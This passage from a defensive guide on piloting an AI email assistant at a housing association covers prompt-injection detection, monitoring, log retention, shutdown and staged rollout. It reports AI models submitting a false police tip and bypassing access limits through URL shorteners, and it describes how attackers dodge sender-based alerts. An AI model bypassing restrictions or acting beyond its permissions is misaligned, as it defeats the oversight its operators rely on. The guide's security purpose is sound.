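Each entry also records the versions of the model and system prompt. An investigator could establish within minutes that the attack fooled both models but obtained nothing, then check this against the tenancy system's log. If the association had kept only the drafts, it would know about an odd sentence but could not rule out that the assistant had opened the neighbour's record.

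The trail does not identify the author, who could be the tenant, somebody with access to the tenant's mailbox or a forger. But a search for the same sender finds two emails from the day before that nobody had looked at, each with one rejected subject.

### Detecting an attack

David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so responding to failed tool and API calls could catch them early. An alert for a second rejected subject from one sender within a week would have warned the team about this attacker a day sooner. However, an attacker who practises on another landlord's copy of the assistant may succeed here at the first attempt and leave no failures. An attacker who changes address each time will also avoid an alert that counts failures by sender, so the team should count them by type as well.

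The team has to describe normal behaviour before it can recognise other departures from it. For each of about 300 emails a day, the drafting assistant should open one tenancy, read a few permitted fields and write one draft. Some departures justify an alert every time, such as opening a second tenancy for the same email or trying to contact an unknown server. Others are a matter of degree, such as a longer draft than usual or a rise in rejected subjects. The team can take its first baseline from the invented benign emails it used in testing, because a baseline from the live mailbox might already include an attack.

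The Australian centre and its partners suggest that a departure from the baseline should pause the agent as well as raise an alert. They also recommend first reviewing cases where a safeguard was triggered or a person refused an action. A draft that an officer rejects is therefore worth reviewing, even if the officer thought it was just badly written.

Decoy records can reveal bulk copying. The association could add 12 invented tenancies to its 12,000 real ones and raise an alert whenever anything opens one, since no genuine email would match them. If an attacker copied 1,000 records at random, the chance of including at least one decoy would be about 65%, but with 100 records it would be only about 10%. Decoys would not detect a former partner looking up a single tenant's address. The decoys' phone numbers could ring in the association's own office, so a call to one would be strong evidence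 of a leak. Staff would have to exclude the decoys from rent letters and other routine jobs, which would otherwise trigger alerts.

Volume limits slow an attacker who avoids the decoys. On a normal day the assistant should open about 300 records. If the tenancy system cut it off at 500, an attacker could open about 200 records a day without reaching the limit, and would need 60 days to copy the whole register. An attacker could also trigger the limit on purpose by sending hundreds of emails, so officers must be able to work without the assistant.

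Staff can report problems that no rule anticipated. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes an incident during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute in which human review was critical to limiting the damage. The housing officers should have a single button for reporting a draft and should hear what became of each report, or they may stop sending them. The association can also state at the bottom of every reply that an AI assistant drafted it, and give tenants a number to call if the reply seems odd. Turner reports that the NCSC similarly encourages organisations to add identifying information to what autonomous agents send out.

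### False alarms at 300 emails a day

A rule that catches more attacks usually flags more harmless emails too. Suppose the pilot receives 6,000 emails in four working weeks and one of them is hostile. The team compares a broad rule, which flags any email with hidden text, with a narrow one, which flags hidden text only if the software has also rejected a subject. The rates here are assumptions:

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
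|---|---|---|
| Harmless emails flagged | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of catching a hostile email | 90% | 60% |
| False alarms a day | 6 | 0.3 |
| False alarms in four weeks | 120 | 6 |
| Checking time, at ten minutes each | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| Expected share of alerts that are real | 0.7% | 9% |

The last row divides the expected number of real alerts by all alerts. For the broad rule, that is 0.9 ÷ 120.9, so about one alert in 134 is real. As with a classifier's false alarms, staff may dismiss the real alert, so the 90% in the table would be lower in practice.

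The association can use both rules if it treats their alerts differently. An alert from the narrow rule should hold the draft and notify the person on duty at once. Alerts from the broad rule can go into a list that somebody reads at the end of the day, with repeated alerts from one sender at the top. Repeated alerts can be harmless, because a tenant whose email signature contains hidden formatting will set off the broad rule every time. Once the team has checked that signature, it can exclude the exact text but should not exempt the sender.

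### A false police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Even a leading AI company can take months to notice what its model has done. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, although their system had marked the tip as spam and no investigator received it.

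This was not a prompt-hacking attack. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

The case is still useful evidence about monitoring. The form accepted the tip, so an alert on failed calls would probably have missed it. An alert whenever an agent performs a new kind of action, such as submitting a form, would have been more likely to catch it. The housing association could easily add this alert, because its assistant should perform only two kinds of action.

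Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using URL shorteners to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. These cases suggest also checking, after a blocked request, whether the agent reached the same material another way.

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). It intends to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). A pilot handling 300 emails a day is much easier to monitor than an AI company's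 automated tests, but the association has far less expertise.

### Why agents' logs are hard to use

The Australian centre and its partners describe agents' logs as very large, often repetitive and loosely structured. If each email used 4,000 tokens, as in the earlier cost estimate, the housing assistant would log 24 million tokens in four weeks, or perhaps 18 million words. Storing this is cheap, but nobody could read it all. The supplier can save the system prompt once and then log only its version number. It should also log a one-line summary of how the system handled each email, so that investigators can search the summaries and open the full text only when needed.

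Searching transcripts can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The search, which relied on an AI agent, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across those in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

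Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The association could do the same on a small scale, using ordinary code to select emails and a person or model to read them. A model that reads logs also reads any prompt injection in them, so it should have no tools, and nobody should close an alert based only on its output.

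An attacker who manipulates the assistant acts under its trusted identity, so the log looks legitimate, as in the procurement example. The Australian centre and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check one another. Each night, the association could compare the tenancy system's log with the mailbox and list every record the assistant opened without a matching email. This comparison would miss a hostile email that led the assistant to misuse the right record, so the log also needs to include the model's outputs.

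The comparison is worthless if an attacker can edit either log. The assistant's account should have no permission to change or delete logs, and the NCSC advises making them immutable where possible, according to Turner. The Australian centre and its partners add that a person should review and approve any request to delete logs.

### Who may read the logs, and how long to keep them

Full logs contain much of the information the association is trying to protect, including tenants' arrears, health problems and phone numbers, so an attacker who reaches them may not need to break into the tenancy system. The logs also record how quickly each of the 40 officers approves drafts. The association should tell the officers this before the pilot starts, and say whether managers may use the logs to judge their work.

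Only two or three named investigators should be able to open the full text of the logs, and the system should record each time they do. Everyone else can work from the one-line summaries, which should contain reference numbers instead of names. The data protection impact assessment has to cover the logs too, and tenants who ask for a copy of their personal data may be entitled to what the logs contain about them.

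The UK GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but sets no period for logs like these. Deleting them after 30 days would protect privacy well, but would leave little to investigate if an attack took as long to discover as the false police tip. A reasonable compromise is to keep full text for 90 days and the summaries for a year, and to suspend deletion as soon as anyone reports an incident. If nobody needs an entry older than a month during the pilot, the association can shorten both periods afterwards.

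### The emergency shutdown

In its August 2026 interim advice, the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an autonomous agent immediately. Turner explains that this may take more than stopping the agent's process. The organisation also needs to be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and cut its connection to the model.

The housing association should not depend on its supplier's help desk to disconnect the assistant. It can itself disable the assistant's accounts in the tenancy system and mailbox, and block the supplier's connection at its own network. The supplier then cuts the link to the model. Disconnecting the assistant is better than deleting the server it runs on, which would destroy evidence.

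The decision record names a manager and a deputy who can stop the pilot without further approval. It would be sensible to let any of the 40 officers pause the assistant too. An unnecessary pause does little harm, since officers can answer a day's emails by hand, but waiting for a manager to come out of a meeting could do much more. Restarting should be harder than pausing. The manager can restart the assistant after a false alarm, but only the director of housing should do so after a real incident, because the director accepted the risk.

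Two people cannot cover nights and weekends, and someone submitted the false police tip at 11:27 on a Saturday night. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments in office hours, when more people are available to watch, and extend them once the controls have proved effective. The housing assistant can leave evening emails until morning.

The manager should practise and time the shutdown before the pilot starts. They should start the test while the assistant is halfway through a batch of emails, and confirm that no more drafts appear and that the old credentials no longer work.

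### The response, in order

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists agent failures, misuse and loss of control among the things a response plan should cover. The same first steps suit all three, which helps because at the start nobody may know which has happened. Suppose an officer realises that a reply she sent yesterday contained another tenant's phone number:

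1. **Stop the agent.** The officer pauses the assistant and calls the manager, who carries out the full shutdown. Officers answer emails by hand.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** The IT team cancels the assistant's keys and open sessions, then tries the old keys to make sure they fail. Cline skipped that check and left a working credential for its attacker.
3. **Preserve the logs.** The association and the supplier suspend automatic deletion and copy their logs somewhere the assistant's accounts cannot reach. They also keep the original email and any sandbox that still exists.
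4. **Find what the assistant read or changed.** Investigators follow the email's reference number through the logs. They then search every other email that the same version handled, and look for the planted text in tenancy notes, where it could take effect again.
5. **Undo it.** Staff remove the planted text, restore altered records and cancel any bookings. The supplier returns the software to its last sound version. The association should also offer to help the tenant change the leaked phone number.
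6. **Notify those affected.** Under the UK GDPR, the association must tell the ICO about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the tenant is high, it must also tell the tenant without undue delay.
7. **Retest.** The team adds the attack to its test set, with several variations, and runs the whole set on the repaired assistant. The director then decides whether to restart the pilot, and whether it should return to an earlier stage.

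The order should change if somebody may be in danger. For example, if the reply contained the address of a tenant hiding from a former partner, a member of staff should phone the tenant as soon as the assistant has stopped, before investigating how the address got into the draft. Analysing the log may take a day, and the former partner could arrive within an hour.

The Australian centre and its partners tell organisations to test their response procedures as well as write them. The housing team could test its procedure in an afternoon with one of the invented emails from the sandbox. The manager would get only the officer's report, and would have to find out from the logs which tenant's number leaked and whether any other reply contained one. If that took until the next morning in a real attack, a quarter of the 72 hours may have gone.

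## Widening access in stages

Once the team has practised shutting the assistant down, it can reasonably connect the assistant to real emails. The association still has to decide when to let more staff use the assistant and whether it should ever do more than draft replies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend progressive deployment, in which an organisation starts an agent with little access and autonomy and increases both in steps. The organisation keeps evaluating the agent to decide whether to take the next step or, after a failure, go back one.

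The agencies want some reductions in access to be automatic, with software restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also recommend evaluating an agent at different levels of autonomy. Months of good drafts, for example, are little evidence that the assistant would book repairs safely. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advised organisations in August to regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk they can tolerate.

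### Four things that can widen separately

| What widens | Example | What it adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 more officers | More people who might paste in hostile text or approve a bad draft |
| Data | Notes about rent arrears | More for a successful attack to reveal |
| Sources of outside text | Contractors' job notes | More people who can attack |
| Permitted actions | Booking repairs | More serious harm, which is harder to undo |

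The number of users is the easiest of these to count, but it matters least for this assistant because it does not limit who can email the association.

Only one of the four should change at a time. Suppose the association adds 40 officers, connects the contractors' notes and allows bookings in the same week, and a neighbour's phone number then appears in a draft. The team would have to investigate three possible causes and their combinations. If it had made only one change, it would know where to look first and could return to a set-up it had already tested.

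Two changes can also combine to create an attack route that neither creates alone. If the assistant reads contractors' notes but cannot book anything, a dishonest contractor can only distort a draft. If it can book repairs but does not read the notes, he has to find another way to manipulate it. With both changes, he could write a note that gets the assistant to book more paid work for him.

A change may also be larger than it looks. If the rent arrears team joins the pilot with its own mailbox and records, the change adds data and sources of outside text as well as users.

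### A plan for the housing association

The plan has five stages and lasts 31 weeks if the assistant passes every gate (the written conditions for moving to the next stage). Throughout the plan, the assistant has no access to the records of tenants known to be at risk.

| Stage | Length | Users | Data and outside text | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prototype | 4 weeks | Developers and testers | Invented tenancies and emails | Drafting in the test sandbox |
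| 2. Past emails | 2 weeks | 4 officers | 600 emails that officers have already answered, with the senders' records | Drafting, but nobody sends the drafts |
| 3. Live drafts | 9 weeks | 4 officers for a week, then 40 | Live emails, with the senders' records | Drafting; an officer checks and sends each reply |
| 4. Repairs | 8 weeks | The same 40 | As in stage 3 | Also booking up to ten repairs a day, of up to £250 each, if an officer approves; no work on locks or doors |
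| 5. More staff | 8 weeks | 120 for four weeks, then up to 600 | As in stage 3 | Whatever has passed its gate |

Stage 2 introduces real emails and the senders' real records together, despite the rule of making one change at a time, because a real email is of little use without the sender's record. This is acceptable because no draft leaves the association. Stage 3 starts with the same four officers, who work with live email for a week before the other 36 users join.

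The thresholds below are illustrative. A "leak" means another tenant's details appear in a draft or leave the system, and a "usable" draft is one an officer would send with only small changes.

| Stage | Gate | Rollback trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No leak in 300 attack trials, or in 50 hours of attacks by an independent firm; 80% of 150 drafts usable | Any leak: fix the fault and restart the count |
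| 2 | No leak in 600 drafts; 80% usable; the 40 officers find 120 of 160 planted errors in training | Any leak: return to stage 1 |
| 3 | No leak from 60 planted attacks; the team notices at least 48 of them; 80% of drafts usable; officers find 30 of 40 planted errors in the second month | Any leak, or the assistant opens an unrelated record: shut down and return to stage 1. Under 70% usable in any week: return to four officers |
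| 4 | Officers refuse 36 of 40 planted false requests; no contractor visits a tenant who did not ask | One false booking: remove the booking tool and return to stage 3 |
| 5 | New users meet the stage 3 standards for four weeks | New users fall below those standards: return to the previous number |

The director of housing decides whether the pilot passes each gate, because each one changes the risk the director has accepted. Stage 4 also needs a new decision record, since the first one excluded bookings. The manager can roll the pilot back without asking. In the post reprinted by New Business, the NCSC says the people responsible should have an incentive to intervene, so the association should not judge the manager by how many staff use the assistant.

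### How to choose the thresholds

The plan tolerates no leaks because a single leaked address could endanger someone. As calculated earlier, attacks could still succeed in about 1% of attempts even after 300 trials without a leak, so stage 1 also requires adaptive attacks. The 50 hours of outside testing are at the lower end of the usual range. Four officers can check the 600 past emails in ten days if each checks 15 a day. These emails test for ordinary mistakes but reveal little about attacks, because their senders did not know an AI system would read them.

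The 80% threshold comes from the time the assistant has to save. If a usable draft saves three minutes and a bad one wastes two, the average saving per email is:

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 minutes

For 300 emails, that is ten hours a day. The saving would disappear if only 40% of drafts were usable. The rollback trigger is 70% rather than 80% so that one slightly poor week does not reverse a decision.

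Stage 3 runs for eight weeks with 40 officers, during which the security team sends 60 hostile emails from test tenancies in the live system. Each email tries to obtain details of another test tenancy, so a successful attack would not expose any real person's details. The team passes if alerts or officers' reports pick up at least 48 of the emails. It would almost always pass if its true detection rate were 90% and almost always fail if the rate were 60%.

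Officers only have to find 75% of planted errors, because people miss things and the software should already have stopped most leaks. Stage 3 measures this in the second month, when attention may have faded. Stage 4 requires 90%, because a false booking sends somebody to a tenant's home. That may be too hard, since participants in Yan's study approved about 40% of the requests they should have refused. At that rate, the officers would refuse only 24 of the 40 false repairs.

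### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that uses official web pages to answer the public's questions. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five early phases of about two weeks each. During the first three, which were internal, colleagues across government tried to break the system. They found some exploits, and the developers added safeguards. A dozen users then tried the chatbot, followed by 1,000 invited users.

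The pilot with 1,000 users showed that answers were not accurate enough for a government website. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Colleagues trying to break the system would probably not have discovered that.

Internal testers jailbroke the chatbot before the next pilot in November 2024. The team strengthened its filters and publicly acknowledged that jailbreaking was still possible (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat*, 2024).

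Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of this pilot and a later one. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. Some received no answer because their questions were ambiguous, so the developers enabled the chatbot to ask for clarification. The second pilot put the chatbot in a mobile app, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. The housing association could sensibly follow this precedent and return to a small group when something else changes.

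The two pilots recorded 508 jailbreak attempts, about one for every 52 questions, and the safeguards blocked them all. This is encouraging, but the count excludes any attempts that nobody recognised. The chatbot also draws only on published government guidance, so these results are little help in judging an assistant that reads emails from strangers.

On 26 March 2026 the team made the chatbot available to all users of the app without publicising it, which let them observe real use before the official launch on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched that of the previous pilot, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

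### Assist

Assist helps UK government communications staff draft and review their work. According to Government Communications' *Supporting communicators with generative AI*, the tool's developers built a prototype in six weeks and started a pilot in November 2023.

In March 2024 assessors rated Assist green on eight of the 14 points in the government's service standard and amber on six. They allowed it to move to a private beta, a trial with invited users, provided the team fixed the amber points within three months and got spending approval. According to the *GCS Co-Pilot alpha assessment report* (2024), which uses the tool's earlier name, the assessors had seen no plan to avoid recruiting mainly volunteers already interested in AI.

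Government Communications' *The people factor* (2025) reports that many of those who signed up already had experience of AI tools and felt confident using them. The team then directed more support to less experienced staff. The housing association could make the same mistake if its first four officers were its keenest, so it should choose at least two who would rather not take part.

Access to Assist grew to more than 2,700 people in 174 organisations, according to the Government Communication Service's *Introducing Assist*. In April 2025 Assist passed its final assessment with a green rating on all 14 points (*Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)* (2025)). The Cabinet Office records that about 6,500 people had access by October. Assist had many more users by then, but it still only produced text, and users decided what to do with it.

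### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome can read web pages, click, and fill in forms using its user's logins. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers that August. In tests with 123 cases, attacks had succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack without the safeguards, an email caused the agent to delete its user's emails.

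An attack success rate of 11.2% would be far too high for a general release. Anthropic argued that internal tests could not reproduce how people really browse, so it looked for volunteers whose work was not sensitive or safety-critical. It also blocked some categories of website, including financial services. The later steps, most of them listed in Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome Release Notes* (2025), often changed several things together:

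| Date | Who had access | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | First release |
| 16 September | 10,000 | Longer tasks that continue while the user does something else |
| 29 September | Everyone left on the waiting list | New default model; work across several browser tabs |
| 15 October | No change | Another default model; image uploads |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks; carrying out an approved plan without asking again |
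| 18 December | Pro, Team and Enterprise plans | Connection to the coding agent Claude Code |
| August 2026 | All paid plans | Acting without approval for every action |

In November 2025, Anthropic partly separated the effects of these changes in its laboratory by comparing four models with the old and improved safeguards. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was the same for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, at 13.8%. The improved safeguards reduced the rate to between 1.4% and 2.4% for all four models. A housing association cannot run comparisons on that scale, so it needs to make its changes one at a time.

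Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 1.4%. Anthropic said that even 1% was a "meaningful risk", but the results contributed to its decision to open the agent to all Max subscribers. By August 2026 newer models resisted every attack in the test Anthropic had developed for the original pilot, so it retired that test and used stronger attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that these had a 16.7% success rate against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. That is nearly twelve times the rate measured nine months earlier for much the same set-up, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

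With the newest safeguards, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic then let the agent act without asking for approval each time, with a classifier checking every action. It still asks before some irreversible or costly actions, and it is off by default for Enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

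### How a staged rollout goes wrong

A pilot can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. For example, after stage 3 ends, the officers may like the assistant and the supplier may keep sending invoices, while the person who read the alerts every evening has moved to another job. The Department for Education's *Service assessments* explains that UK government services have to pass an assessment at the end of each main phase as a condition of their spending approval. One service approved for public beta had to pass a further assessment before it could drop the beta label, cut its team or switch off the system it was replacing (*Get approval to spend Beta amber evidence review* (2024)). The housing association can set both the budget and the assistant's credentials to expire on the last day of each stage, so that the pilot stops unless someone decides to continue it.

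Permission creep is the gradual build-up of access that an agent does not need. For example, the supplier might give the assistant access to all 12,000 records for an afternoon to investigate a fault, then forget to revoke it. Every permission should therefore have an owner and an expiry date. Once a month, the IT team should check the permissions on the assistant's account against the decision record and remove any that are unrecorded or unused. The Australian centre and its partners add that an agent should never be able to change its own privileges.

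Officers can also start using the assistant for new tasks while its permissions stay the same. Those who trust it to draft replies about dripping taps might start using it to draft eviction letters. The Assist team sampled anonymised prompts to see what people used the tool for, then built software to spot common uses and misuse. The housing team could read 50 drafts a month to see how officers use the assistant.

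A pilot may run without incident only because nobody attacked it. If the assistant handles more than 12,000 emails in nine weeks and none is hostile, its defences have not been tested, and the manager could mistake the lack of incidents for evidence of safety. The planted attacks test those defences, so the manager's report should state how many attacks the assistant faced as well as how many succeeded. A real attacker may still try something the security team has not thought of.

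The supplier may change the model partway through the pilot, as Anthropic did twice during its preview. The first sign might be that drafts become longer or officers reject more of them. The supplier's notice or the version number in the logs should confirm the change. The team should then repeat the stage 1 tests and run a sample of past emails through the new model before it handles live ones. The current stage then starts again, because results from two different models should not be combined. Refusing every update would be a mistake, since Opus 4.5 did much worse than its successors against the newer attacks.

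### What slow rollout costs

GOV.UK Chat took two and a half years of development and trials, and the GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users when the chatbot launched (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). Many people who might have found it useful had to wait, but in that time its accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, partly because better models became available. Over the 15,000 questions asked during the unpublicised launch, that improvement would mean about 2,100 fewer inaccurate answers.

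Going straight from the prototype to 40 officers would bring the housing association's full saving forward by three weeks, or about 150 hours of staff time. At an assumed £25 an hour, widening access in stages therefore costs £3,750, which is a small price for finding a leak before it reaches a tenant.

However, extending a stage does not always make it safer. Each extra week of live drafting exposes the assistant to another 1,500 outside emails, so a stage should be extended only if the association still has something to learn from it. Delay also leaves other staff without an approved tool, which may encourage them to use personal chatbots.

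The booking stage has the weakest case. If each booking saved three minutes, ten bookings a day would save half an hour, and officers would spend some of that time checking requests. The stage also adds the most dangerous permission in the plan for the smallest benefit. Unless the association has a much better reason to automate repair bookings, it should skip stage 4 and offer the drafting version to more staff.

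It could also give all 600 staff a simpler writing tool much sooner, with no connection to the mailbox or tenancy records. Assist's users report saving about three hours a week, although Government Communications warns that people often overestimate such savings. If the 560 staff outside the pilot each saved even one hour a week, the organisation would lose 560 hours of staff time for every week of unnecessary delay, compared with the 50 hours a week that the housing assistant might save.
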